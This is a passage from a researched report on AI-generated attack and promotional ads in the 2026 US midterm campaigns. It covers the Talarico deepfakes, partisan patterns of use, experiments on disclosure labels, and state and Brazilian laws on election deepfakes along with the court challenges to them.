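The song parody is the clearest fabrication. Set to a tune from *The Sound of Music*, it has Talarico sing about changing the gender of other people's children. Talarico had said in an interview that June that he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors. Few viewers can have believed that he really wore the dress and sang, but the parody could still have misled them about his position. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher who studies how false beliefs spread, told Axios that bad feelings about a public figure can persist even when people recognize that a video is synthetic.

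Citizens for Sanity released six AI ads about Talarico within several days, and the ads had roughly 1.4 million impressions on Facebook by June 22. An impression is one appearance on a screen, so fewer people than that saw the ads. The Washington Examiner reported that the group paid a six-figure sum for the campaign that included the song.

Responding to attacks like these can also take up the target's time. Talarico answered Paxton's ad with a video about his efforts to ban deepfakes, and both Tuquero and Rogelberg quote researchers who worry that candidates will spend more of the campaign correcting fabrications and less presenting their plans. Comparing votes won and lost per ad leaves this out. If one side can produce six attacks in a few days and the other has to decide each time whether to reply, the attacker may gain something even when no viewer changes their mind.

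AI attack ads also risk a backlash. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell, thought that Paxton had taken an unnecessary risk and would probably have done better to rely on Talarico's real quotes alone. Her guess is reasonable, especially for ads built on an opponent's real words, since the sponsor had the safer option of just quoting them. Nobody seems to have tested the AI version of such an ad against the plain quotes.

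CBS News' *James Talarico wins Texas 2026 Senate election, flipping seat for Democrats* (2026) reported that Talarico won by 55.1% to 43.0%. In the race for Texas attorney general on the same day, the Democrat Nathan Johnson won by 52.4% to 45.9%, so Talarico's margin was nearly 6 points wider. This difference isn't enough to conclude that the AI ads backfired, because the two Democrats faced different opponents, and the Senate race had its own issues and far more publicity. Without the ads, Talarico's lead might have been a point or two larger, or the same.

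### What AI changed for the people who make ads

The most visible change is that an ad can now show an opponent in any scene. Adrian Shelley of the advocacy group Public Citizen told Tuquero that fabrications like the Talarico ads would once have needed a "full movie studio", and that few candidates would have gone to that trouble to make something viewers could still tell was fake. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) collected examples from the primaries. In Kentucky, an ad showed the Republican congressman Thomas Massie holding hands with two left-wing Democrats and checking into a hotel with them. Massie's supporters responded with AI ads, including one that showed the challenger abandoning Donald Trump in a foxhole. In Georgia, a candidate for governor ran an ad made entirely with AI that showed an opponent shoveling money into a furnace.

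Campaigns have long implied guilt by association by placing photographs of an opponent and an unpopular politician side by side. AI lets them fabricate scenes of the two embracing. The New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026), found Republicans using AI to put opponents next to figures such as Hillary Clinton.

Candidates also used AI to promote themselves. Jasmine Crockett, who ran against Talarico in the Democratic primary, used it to enlarge the crowd in one of her ads. Andrew Cuomo appeared as a subway conductor, a stockbroker and a window washer in an AI ad for his New York mayoral campaign. *Campaigns Make Use of AI in Attacks* (Caldwell, 2026) describes a largely AI-made video of the New Jersey Democrat Josh Gottheimer boxing Trump, which both presents Gottheimer as a fighter and insults the president.

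AI ads are cheaper to make, as Bonn (2026) notes in *AI Is Reshaping Political Ads*, but the saving matters little on television. The average ad on Wesleyan's October list had about $620,000 of spending behind it, nearly all of which would have gone to delivering the ad. Hewitt and colleagues assumed in their simulation that an ordinary campaign ad costs $15,000 to produce. If AI had eliminated that cost, it would have saved the sponsor of an average listed ad a little over 2%.

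The saving is worth much more to a candidate without an advertising budget. According to the Wesleyan Media Project (2026), more than $112 million went into ads for the Texas Senate race between September 8 and September 27, but Paxton, the Republican candidate, spent almost nothing. Over the following two weeks he spent $670,000, while Talarico spent $16.6 million. Outside groups paid for most of the race's advertising. Paxton could post a striking AI video on X for little more than the cost of making it and let reporters spread it. Because the Wesleyan totals measure spending, they capture little of this use of AI.

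The speed of AI tools is probably as useful to campaigns as their low price, because campaigns work to fixed deadlines. Making six ads in several days would be a heavy workload for a conventional film crew. Fast production also helps a campaign answer an attack or exploit a remark while people are still talking about it, and it helps equally with a positive ad, such as one about an endorsement received that morning.

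Most AI use by consultants never shows up on screen. In a 2026 survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, which Greenwood describes, 83% of political professionals used AI tools for work at least once a week, up from 59% a year earlier. Nearly half used them several times a day. Political professionals use AI to draft and refine scripts, produce voiceovers, analyze data and write fundraising emails. The 220 ads are a small number compared with this routine use. The list would not normally include an attack ad that combined a chatbot-written script with ordinary footage of the opponent, or a biographical ad made the same way.

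### Why most of the sponsors were Republican

Republican campaigns and groups accounted for 81% of the AI ads in the October count and 88% of the spending on them. Deck gives 90% for the full campaign. Republicans had more money, but not nearly enough to explain these shares. In Senate races from September 28 to October 11, ads for Republican candidates cost $267 million and ads for Democrats $196 million, so the Republican share was 58%.

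Travis Ridout, another of Wesleyan's directors, attributes the gap to the parties' voters. Campaigns adopt new technology slowly because they worry about how their own supporters will react, and Ridout expects Republican voters to be neutral or favorable toward AI because leaders such as Trump have promoted it. Isabel Linzer, an analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, says the Trump administration's regular use of AI images makes using them seem normal. A November 2025 study by the center found that campaigns were still wary of generative AI because they feared how the press and public would respond. The consultants' survey fits both explanations, since more Republicans than Democrats reported using AI every day.

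Those explanations come from observers. Republicans who defend particular ads tend to call them satire or point out that the quotes are real. A candidate for governor of New York used the satire defense after Democrats complained to election officials.

Democrats largely avoided fabricated attacks because they were betting that voters' dislike of such material would make it a liability, according to Tech Times UK's *Voters Could See a Flood of AI Political Ads in US Midterms* (2026). Talarico's campaign followed this approach when it accused Paxton and his allies of resorting to AI because they could not win on the facts. This position is easier to take when the other side is making most of the ads, and Democrats didn't hold to it consistently, as Crockett's crowd shows.

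In an October survey by the foundation of the consultants' association, 95% of likely voters called it unacceptable for a campaign to make an AI video of an opponent saying something the opponent never said, and 84% called it unacceptable to generate a voice that sounds like the campaign's own candidate. These answers suggest that voters disapprove of flattering uses of AI almost as much as hostile ones, so their disapproval would do little to push a campaign from attack to praise. It might instead discourage campaigns from using cloned voices and faces at all. Hungarians condemned AI videos in similar numbers, but nobody has shown how many votes the disapproval moved in either country.

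Republican tolerance of AI ads may not last. Rogelberg cites a Gallup poll in which 63% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats opposed a data center in their area. The poll is only weak evidence, since people can oppose a local data center without minding AI ads.

As in Hungary, both sides could buy the same tools at the same price, so price does not explain why Republicans made about seven times as many AI ads as Democrats.

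### Did the ads become more negative?

Nobody seems to have measured what share of AI ads are attacks. Wesleyan's May and September releases sort the ads by party and by AI label but not by tone, and coverage of the October release gives no attack share. The Washington Examiner wrote in June that campaigns used AI almost exclusively for attacks, and The Texas Tribune (2026) wrote that candidates in the Texas primaries were using it to mock opponents and dramatize attacks, but both claims were based on reporters' impressions.

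The June Axios article describes about ten ads or sets of ads, enough for a rough check. Six attack an election opponent, two promote the sponsor, one is a joke video of Crockett, Trump and others as babies, and one briefly mocks two lobbies. So most of the AI ads that people noticed were probably attacks, but "almost exclusively" looks too strong. The share of attacks among all ads that used AI is likely to be even lower, because reporters choose the most outrageous cases for an article like this.

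The tone of the campaign as a whole is also unknown. In 2024, pure attacks made up 29% of candidates' airings and 71% of outside groups', but comparable counts for 2026 do not appear to be available yet. Wesleyan's releases in the last weeks of the campaign covered spending, issues and AI ads, and as of late November the latest one listed was dated October 30. PBS News' *Campaigns spend big to sway voters with increasingly personal attack ads* (2026) described the closing attacks as more personal and more artificial, which may be right but is not a measurement. Semblen's breakdown of outside spending in 2026 has no matching figure for an earlier election.

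If the 2026 figures turn out more negative, AI might be responsible, or campaigns might have attacked more for unrelated reasons. Even if the figures are about the same, AI may have changed how campaigns made the attacks they would have run anyway. Spending totals limit how much the known AI ads can have raised the attack share of spending. Political ad spending passed $7 billion before the end of October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so the $187 million spent on those AI ads is less than 2.7% of the total. If every one of them was an attack, and the sponsors would have spent all the money on promotional ads without AI, the attack share would have risen by less than 3 points. If half of the ads replaced other attacks, the rise would be about 1.3 points.

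If the count missed so many AI ads that actual spending on them was three times as high, the maximum would rise to 8 points. But researchers are best at finding AI ads that fabricate attacks, so the ads they missed would probably contribute less to negativity than the ones they found. The calculation excludes free posts.

The Texas ads suggest that a good part of the spending on AI ads replaced spending on other attack ads. Republicans were already using the half-quoted welcome mat remark, and the March ad repeated posts that any opposition researcher would have found. Most ads from outside groups and party committees were attacks long before AI, so without it these sponsors would usually have run other attacks, though perhaps duller ones.

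There is also direct evidence of a change in ad topics that had little to do with AI. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Discussion of Government Ethics Peaks in 2026, Driven by Pro-Democratic Advertising* (2026) compares television ads from September 7 to October 11 in every election since 2012. The table gives the percentage of airings that mentioned government ethics in the six most recent elections.

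| Election | House, pro-Democratic | House, pro-Republican | Senate, pro-Democratic | Senate, pro-Republican |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 17.0 | 11.0 | 17.6 | 12.7 |
| 2018 | 13.2 | 9.3 | 10.2 | 11.5 |
| 2020 | 7.0 | 5.8 | 7.6 | 13.9 |
| 2022 | 7.0 | 7.9 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| 2024 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 2026 | 27.6 | 18.5 | 30.4 | 5.6 |

An ad can mention ethics without attacking anyone, for example by promising to ban stock trading by members of Congress. The 2026 House figures also come from software that analyzed only the ads' sound. Still, many of these ads presumably accuse an opponent of corruption. The increase was largest among Democrats, who made only about an eighth of the AI ads. Ethics also came up in 15.1% of Senate airings in 2016, when no campaign had generative AI, almost as often as in 2026 (16.2%). Scandals and the party in power can change what campaigns attack, and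 how often, without any change in technology.

The growing role of outside groups could change the campaign's tone much more than the AI ads on Wesleyan's list. In the two weeks to October 11, outside groups paid for 82% of the advertising in Ohio's Senate race and about 48% in Georgia's. If groups and candidates attacked at their 2024 rates, and candidates bought all the ads that groups didn't, about 63% of the ads in Ohio and 49% in Georgia would be attacks. That 14-point gap is several times the most that the known AI ads could have added to the national share of attack ads.

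When the tone figures appear, the fairest comparison will be with the same weeks of 2022, the last midterm, because candidates become more negative as Election Day approaches and presidential years bring different advertisers. A better test of AI's role would be whether Republican sponsors, who used it heavily, became more negative since 2022 than Democratic sponsors did, after allowing for how much of each party's advertising came from outside groups. Even then, an effect would be hard to detect. If Republicans spent half of the $7 billion and 90% of the money that went to AI ads, those ads were about 5% of what they bought, and switching all of them from praise to attack would raise the party's attack share by only 5 points.

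## AI labels on political ads: experiments and state laws

Most US states now require a label on at least some political ads made with AI. A 2024 experiment found that voters think less of a candidate whose attack ad carries such a label, so these laws could make AI attacks lose votes without banning them. But most of the AI ads that researchers identified in 2026 had no label.

### A label that hurt only the attacker

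Scott Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, and three coauthors showed about 1,000 people ads for invented county commission candidates in real districts. Brennen described the design in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). Each participant saw two ads. Some ads had no label, and others had the wording that Michigan or Florida requires. Michigan's label says the video was "manipulated by technical means" and that the speech or conduct did not occur. Florida's mentions generative AI but not manipulation. The candidates were Republican, Democratic or of no clear party. Participants rated how appealing and trustworthy the candidates were and how accurate the ad was.

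When an attack ad had no label, people rated the attacker and the target about equally. With a label, the attacker's ratings fell significantly, while the target's did not change.

If that result holds in real races, a label makes AI attacks less useful to a campaign, because it increases the backlash against the attacker without increasing the damage to the opponent. But a campaign can avoid the label by attacking without AI. Suppose that, for the same price, a fabricated scene of the opponent would gain a campaign 1,200 votes, an ordinary attack 1,100 and a promotional ad 1,000. If a label reduces the fabricated ad's gain by 150 votes, the campaign does best with the ordinary attack, and its tone stays negative. The label would lead it to choose the promotional ad only if that were already its second-best option.

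Labels seem to hurt promotional ads too. According to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*, people found candidates less trustworthy and less appealing when the ads promoting them had a label. The main result compares the attacker with the target, not with a candidate who ran a positive ad, so it can't show whether labels hurt attack ads more than positive ones.

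The result for attack ads also needs to be replicated, because Brennen and his coauthors had not predicted it. If they divided 1,000 people evenly among the three versions, each group had about 330. Comparing two groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.2 standard deviations or more, so the study could have missed a smaller change in the target's ratings. The candidates were also invented, which tends to exaggerate backlash.

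Unexpectedly, labels led people to rate candidates from their own party and candidates with no party lower, but not those from the opposing party. Brennen thinks ratings of the other side were already too low to fall much further. If so, a label might reduce donations and supporters' enthusiasm more than it reduces votes from undecided voters, since campaigns show many of their online ads to their own supporters.

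### The consultants' own study

In a more recent test, the label lowered trust even when the ad contained no AI material. The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) sponsored the test. The association's members make campaign ads, increasingly with AI, and would benefit from looser labeling rules, so the findings need more scrutiny than Brennen's.

The study reported in Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* used a contrast ad for an invented mayoral candidate. It compared a conventional version with one that had the same script but used AI to generate the candidate's voice and facial expressions. Different groups saw each version with and without the notice "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence" and recorded their reactions moment by moment. Approval dropped sharply when the notice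 appeared, although people also paid more attention to the ad from that point.

For the conventional version, this notice was false. The result shows that the notice reduces trust regardless of the ad's content, so a cautious campaign could lose trust by labeling an ad just because an editor used AI to clean up the sound. It does not show that labels on AI ads make people distrust genuine ads without labels, which would be a more serious problem.

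Both studies found that many people never noticed the label. In the consultants' study, trust fell when the notice was in large type, but many viewers missed it in small type. Missed labels may partly explain why Brennen's team found small effects. If only half of viewers see a label, its average effect is half as large as its effect on those who see it. Sponsors who expect a label to hurt them will use the smallest type the law allows, so rules about type size may matter as much as the requirement to include a label.

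A label's wording also affects what viewers suspect. Brennen's participants generally assumed ordinary video editing when they saw Michigan's label or no label, and they thought of AI only when the label mentioned it. In the consultants' study, people who knew less about technology lost more trust when they saw the notice. According to Campaign Trend Podcast, the notice also helped these viewers the least. A notice does little to inform voters if it makes them suspicious without helping them tell what is fake.

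### Disapproval without a penalty for the party

Lower trust does not necessarily mean fewer votes. In Verasight's 2026 poll of 1,000 people, *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life*, a plurality said they would penalize candidates who use AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2026) used three studies, covering more than 7,600 Americans in total, to test whether people think less of a party when they learn that its candidates have used AI deceptively.

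In the first, 1,199 people judged short descriptions of ways campaigns use AI. The table shows the share who answered above the midpoint of a seven-point scale.

| Use of AI | Worried by it | Considered it a violation of norms |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake attacking an opponent | 71.6% | 68.3% |
| Deceptive deepfake promoting the candidate | 71.8% | 68.8% |
| Harmless deepfake | 56.4% | 57.1% |
| Writing campaign material | 62.9% | 55.1% |

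As in the consultants' October survey, people objected to flattering fakes about as much as to hostile ones.

The third study tested whether voters penalize a party when its candidates use AI deceptively. It recruited about 1,500 each of Democrats, Republicans and independents. Some read about deceptive AI use by Democratic candidates, others about the same conduct by Republican candidates, and a control group read nothing. Democrats and Republicans were more likely to see a norm violation when they read about their own party, but they did not like the party any less. Independents didn't change their ratings significantly either, and further tests ruled out any substantial shift.

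The party study and Brennen's experiment measured different things, so their results do not necessarily conflict. People already have firm opinions of the Democratic and Republican parties, so one more piece of bad news changes little. They know nothing about the invented county commissioner in Brennen's experiment except what the ad tells them. A voter could also think less of a particular candidate without changing their view of the party. In addition, participants in the party study read about deceptive ads instead of watching one. A well-known Senate candidate probably risks some backlash, but less than Brennen's experiment suggests.

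The clearest effect was on support for regulation. In the second study, 38% of people who read about deceptive uses of AI in campaigns supported a complete stop to AI development and use, compared with 29% of the control group. Little of this backlash falls on the campaign that fabricates a video, because it is spread across everyone who develops or uses AI.

### A label does little to repair the damage

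Supporters of labels mainly want to protect voters and the person depicted. The privacy group EPIC argues in *Demystifying Generative AI Disclosures* that people who see a notice on a deepfake learn that the person in it did not really do or say what it shows, so they can better check the facts. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) suggests that an AI ad in which James Talarico sings about transgender children could make voters doubt the accusation, and that even a more credible ad might then be less likely to convince them.

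Brennen's results offer little support for this. If the label had led people to discount the accusation, they should have rated the target higher when the ad was labeled than when it wasn't, but the label did not measurably change the target's ratings. This may be partly because many viewers missed the label.

Labels can fail to make messages less persuasive even when people believe them. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested messages about public policies on 1,601 Americans. The messages were labeled as written by AI, labeled as written by a human, or left unlabeled. Almost 95% of those who saw a label believed it, yet the AI label did not significantly change how persuasive the messages were. Older people, however, reacted more negatively to messages with the AI label than to those with the human one.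 Labels may matter more for video, because a fabricated video is false evidence, while an argument can be sound whoever wrote it.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that people consider labeled content less accurate, but that labels have few other effects. Similarly, in the laboratory study *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), labels on pictures of faces changed the brain responses associated with judging an image but not the one associated with emotion. The study didn't use political ads, so it only hints that a frightening scene could still frighten people who know it is synthetic.

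### What the state laws cover

About 31 states regulate political deepfakes and at least 28 require disclosure, according to Walker's *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (2026). Other counts differ slightly because the laws vary. Nearly all of these laws are recent. The R Street Institute, a think tank, counted 15 state laws in 2024 alone. Of the first 20 states to act, 17 required labels and three chose bans, according to its *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025).

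The table combines the typical features described by Gueorguieva and colleagues, FiftyPlusOne and the law firm Wiley (*AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, 2026).

| Part of the law | Usual rule | AI ads it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Content | A "materially deceptive" depiction, such as a candidate saying something they never said | AI-written scripts, synthetic scenery |
| Intent | In many states, an intent to harm a candidate or deceive voters | Many flattering videos |
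| Timing | The last 30 to 120 days before an election | Ads from earlier in the campaign |
| Exemptions | Satire, parody and news reports | Ads that a sponsor can defend as a joke |

In most states a candidate shown in an ad can sue the sponsor to have it taken down, but in Maryland only the state can enforce the law. Penalties range from small fines to felony charges and jail. Colorado and Washington also require a label in the file's metadata, the hidden information that software can read.

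Some laws are broader. In spring 2026, Tennessee's legislature passed a bill that requires a notice on political ads made entirely or partly with generative AI, according to State and Federal Communications (2026). Voters seem to prefer this approach. In Verasight's poll, 73.7% wanted campaigns to disclose every use of AI to write or generate messages. Brennen's participants considered labeling all AI uses, labeling only deceptive uses, and banning deceptive uses, and they liked labeling only deceptive uses least.

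Narrow labeling laws are more likely than broad ones to discourage attacks in particular. If a law covers only depictions meant to harm a candidate, campaigns must label hostile deepfakes but not flattering ones. Under a law that covers every use of AI, a fabricated confession carries the same notice as a promotional ad with an AI-generated sunrise. Voters learn more about how campaigns use AI under the broader law, but it weakens any incentive to switch from attacks to praise.

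### No federal label

In September 2024 the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, decided not to write new rules for AI ads. It said the existing ban on fraudulently posing as another candidate's campaign applies whatever technology someone uses. The ban covers a fake message that seems to come from the opponent's campaign, but usually not an attack ad that names its real sponsor.

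The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, proposed in 2024 requiring television and radio stations to announce when a political ad contains AI material. The proposal did not cover social media. The Wesleyan Media Project confirmed in September 2026 that there was still no federal disclaimer requirement.

Congress has considered both labels and criminal penalties in two bills, neither of which is law. In October 2026 Representative Shontel Brown proposed requiring simulated or altered video and audio of candidates to carry either a written disclaimer or an "AI" symbol resembling the copyright sign. An earlier bill, summarized by the National Conference of State Legislatures, would have made distributing paid political messages with deceptive AI audio a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

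### Why most AI ads had no label

Only 27% of the AI ads on Wesleyan's October list carried a label. The true share is probably lower, because the researchers found some of the ads by searching for labels.

In the September count, 31% of the ads had a label, but those ads accounted for only 22% of the spending. Spending averaged roughly $350,000 per labeled ad and $550,000 per unlabeled ad.

Many of the unlabeled ads may have been legal. The Wesleyan list includes any ad known to use AI, not just those that show a candidate doing something that never happened. The laws' time limits exclude many others. For an election on November 3, a 60-day window opens on September 4, the day Wesleyan published its list of 164 ads. In a state with that limit, an ad could legally have run all summer without a label, unless it appeared shortly before a primary. A 30-day window would not have opened until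 October 4.

The dates when these laws apply can be disputed. Texas bans deceptive AI videos in the last 30 days before an election instead of requiring labels. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick's campaign ran ads there showing an AI version of his opponent, Vikki Goodwin, at a football game in a shirt reading "taxes" instead of "Texas". According to Walker, Goodwin filed a criminal complaint in September and argued that the 30 days should be counted back from the start of early voting. Patrick's campaign removed the ads, and a spokesperson called the video "obvious parody", which also raised a question about the exemption for jokes.

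Some sponsors appear to have ignored the rules. *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026) describes a 43-second ad for Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York. In the ad, synthetic versions of Governor Kathy Hochul and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, walk through a park and have a conversation that makes them look bad. The ad identifies Blakeman's campaign as its sponsor but never mentions AI. *Democrats file complaint over Blakeman's AI-generated campaign ads* (Hughes, 2026) reports that state Democrats alleged Blakeman was breaking a law that requires political communications to state clearly when they use AI.

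Legal threats can give an ad's sponsor material for another video. Rebecca Cooke, a Democratic House candidate in Wisconsin, sent Representative Derrick Van Orden a cease-and-desist letter over AI videos that attributed invented words to her. Van Orden responded by posting an AI video of a duck shouting "cease and desist".

The laws are also difficult to enforce. Gueorguieva and colleagues point out that state election boards often lack the technical skill to identify AI material, and that there have been too few court cases to make clear which uses the laws cover. Overall, they found no measurable difference in AI use between candidates in states with and without AI election laws, though candidates in federal races used modestly less AI in states with these laws. The overall result is weak evidence that the laws failed, because the study measured all detectable AI text and images, including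 biographies and policy pages that most of the laws do not cover.

Nobody has worked out how many of the roughly 160 unlabeled ads on Wesleyan's October list broke a law. That would require checking where and when each ad ran and what scene it depicted.

### What labels can achieve

Labels are most likely to deter candidates, who attack less than outside groups do and have more to fear from backlash. Brennen's experiment tested ads from candidates, so it can't show whether a label on an outside group's ad would hurt the candidate the ad is meant to help. If it would not, labels would give campaigns another reason to leave fabricated attacks to their allies. Anonymous accounts can leave the label off.

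Even a small label may also make some consultants comfortable making AI ads they would otherwise have avoided. In an AAPC survey cited by FiftyPlusOne, 20% of Republican consultants considered it ethical to make an entire ad with AI without telling the public, but 68% considered it ethical with disclosure. Among Democratic consultants, the figures were 11% and 56%.

At the current rate of compliance, the absence of a label gives voters almost no information. If 5% of political ads contain AI material and 27% of those carry a label, an ad without a label still has a 3.7% chance of containing AI material, only slightly less than the 5% chance for any political ad. Wider compliance would help, but people would also have to notice the labels.

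A notice about AI also does not tell voters whether the accusation is true. A label on the March ad, in which a synthetic Talarico reads real posts, would have been accurate but might have led people to doubt that the posts were real. When critics quoted only half of the welcome mat remark, the quotation was misleading, but no AI label applied. Michigan's wording is more useful because it states that the speech or conduct did not occur, but it still does not distinguish real words from a staged performance of them. A more informative label for the March ad would say that Talarico wrote the posts but never recorded the video.

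## Bans on fabricated election media: California, Minnesota and Brazil

By the 2024 elections, California, Minnesota and Brazil had gone further than requiring labels and banned deceptive AI portrayals of candidates. A federal judge has since stopped California from enforcing its two laws against the people and companies that sued. Minnesota's ban remains in force while two lawsuits continue, and Brazil made its rules stricter for 2026.

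### The Harris video and California's two laws

On July 26, 2024, the right-wing commentator Christopher Kohls posted a mock campaign ad for Kamala Harris. In it, an AI copy of her voice calls her "a deep state puppet" and says she is the candidate because Joe Biden exposed his senility in a debate. Kohls labeled the video a parody, but Elon Musk reposted it without saying so. It then gained more than 100 million views, according to a brief by Alliance Defending Freedom (2026), a legal group that opposes the California laws. Governor Gavin Newsom wrote that the video "should be illegal", and on September 17 he signed two bills.

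In the 120 days before an election, AB 2839 banned people from spreading realistic fake audio, images or video of a candidate doing or saying something they never did or said, if the fake was "reasonably likely" to harm the candidate's reputation or chances of winning. Anyone who received the material could sue for damages, even over a repost. Parody was legal only with a notice, in type so large that the notice would have filled the whole screen in many videos.

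AB 2655 applied to platforms with at least a million users in California. When someone reported a video, the platform had 36 hours to reply and 72 hours to remove it if it met a similar definition. The platform also had to find and remove copies. This law exempted satire without defining it. Candidates, elected officials and prosecutors could go to court to enforce the law.

### Why a judge rejected both laws

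Kohls sued on the day Newsom signed the bills. The satirical site The Babylon Bee, the video platform Rumble and Musk's company X Corp. later filed their own challenges, and the court combined them with his as *Kohls v. Bonta*. Judge John Mendez suspended AB 2839 in October 2024 and ruled it unconstitutional in August 2025.

In *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), Mendez accepted that deepfakes threaten elections. One of the state's examples was a 2024 robocall that used a fake Biden voice to tell people in New Hampshire not to vote. But under strict scrutiny, a state that restricts political speech because of its content must show that no less restrictive measure would work, and California had not shown this.

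Mendez objected that AB 2839 discriminated by viewpoint because it banned fakes that could harm a candidate but allowed ones that could help. Banning only hostile fakes gives campaigns a reason to switch from attack to praise, but it also makes the ban hard to defend in an American court.

Mendez also found the law too vague. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might please some voters and anger others, so nobody can say in advance whether it would hurt the candidate. At the hearing, the state's lawyer took no position on whether the law covered the Harris video. Mendez also wrote that requiring a notice on parody "would kill the joke".

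He suggested that California could instead ban false statements about when, where or how to vote, or allow only candidates who were actually harmed to sue. The first option would not cover fabricated attacks on opponents. The second could still deter them, and it resembles defamation law, which already lets the injured person sue.

AB 2655 failed for a different reason. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Mendez held that removing or labeling a post is a publisher's decision, so the state could not force platforms to do either. The court's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) therefore did not address free speech.

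The order on AB 2839 protects only the people who sued, and the order on AB 2655 protects only X and Rumble. California has agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against other online services, but that agreement ends if an appeals court overturns the judgment. The state appealed in September 2025, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page kept by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* describes the briefs that both sides had filed by March 2026. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled yet.

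### Minnesota's ban is still in force

Minnesota passed its ban in 2023. The current text, in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election*, makes it a crime to share a deepfake of someone without their consent in order to injure a candidate or influence an election. The deepfake must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe, and the person sharing it must know that it is fake or recklessly ignore the possibility. The ban applies in the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and after absentee voting begins.

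A first offense normally carries up to 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine. The fine is small compared with the cost of a television ad, but a convicted candidate for state or local office also loses the nomination or the office. Suppose a fabricated attack raises a candidate's chance of winning from 50% to 51%. If the candidate's risk of conviction after winning is more than about 2%, the attack makes them less likely to hold the office. Candidates for Congress don't face this penalty. Outside groups have no office to lose, so the ban could shift fabricated attacks to them.

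Minnesota's consent rule also restricts attacks more than praise, because candidates can agree to flattering fakes of themselves but won't agree to damaging ones. The law has this effect even though, unlike California's, it doesn't distinguish between fakes that help and fakes that harm. The main positive ads it covers are fake endorsements.

No court has decided whether this version is constitutional. Kohls challenged it in *Kohls v. Ellison*, along with Mary Franson, a Republican state representative who had shared Musk's unlabeled post of the Harris video. In February 2026 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the law during the lawsuit. It held that Kohls has no grounds to sue because a video labeled as parody is not a deepfake under the statute (Colloton, 2026). Franson does have grounds, since a reasonable person could take the unlabeled post for real, but she had voted for the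 law herself and waited 16 months to ask for the suspension.

So Kohls could legally post the video, but someone who shared it without the label may have committed a crime. In a petition for a rehearing, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) objected that the word "parody" was only in the video's title and that, under the statute, only a video's realism matters. The objection has some merit, because a copied video can easily lose its title. State officials had argued that nobody would believe the video even without a label, but their own expert testified that people often can't tell whether a deepfake is real.

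X Corp. brought a separate case, *X Corp. v. Ellison*, in 2025. That December, Judge Laura Provinzino dismissed its Section 230 claim because X had not shown that it ever shares deepfakes to influence an election, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. Its free-speech claim remains. The appeals court has since declined to rehear Kohls and Franson's case. That case is on hold for possible coordination with X's, according to *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), a page by their lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. Minnesota can enforce the ban in the meantime, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

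Rulings elsewhere suggest that it may not survive. A federal judge struck down Hawaii's similar law in January 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026), and another judge ruled against Montana's that September (Hansen, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*).

### Brazil's electoral court makes and enforces the rules

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) writes detailed campaign rules and judges disputes. It regulated AI in 2024 because no federal law did, according to *Uma aproximação ao uso de inteligência artificial nas eleições brasileiras* (Santano, 2025). Its Resolution 23.732 requires a prominent notice on AI-made campaign material. It also bans synthetic audio or video that creates or alters a person's image or voice to help or harm a candidacy, even with that person's permission. A candidate who breaks the ban can lose their registration or, after the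 election, their office.

Brazil's rule, unlike California's, treats flattering and hostile deepfakes alike. It forbids candidates from dubbing their own speeches with a cloned voice and from faking an opponent's confession.

Removal can be fast. Under the TSE's general rules for online campaigning, a judge's removal order normally gives a platform at least 24 hours to comply, or less in exceptional cases. The 2024 resolution also made platforms liable if they failed to immediately remove certain risky content, including AI material without the required notice. For falsehoods about the voting system, local judges must follow the TSE's earlier rulings on identical content. According to slides from TRE-MT, the regional electoral court in Mato Grosso, this also applies to clips and close variations, so nobody has to argue the case again for each copy.

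For the October 2026 general election, the TSE added a blackout from 72 hours before the vote to 24 hours after it (Richter, 2026, *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*). During that time, nobody may post new AI-made or AI-altered material that uses the image, voice or statements of a candidate or public figure, even without paid promotion (O Popular, 2026). The blackout addresses late attacks that an opponent has no time to answer. It is also easier to enforce than a ban on deception, because officials only have to show that AI was used, not that the material is false or harmful. But it also blocks harmless and flattering material.

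Figures on enforcement are incomplete. Azevedo analyzed 101 rulings on deepfakes by regional electoral courts from Brazil's 2024 local elections, which took place in more than 5,500 municipalities. These rulings don't cover disputes that ended with a local judge or deepfakes that nobody reported.

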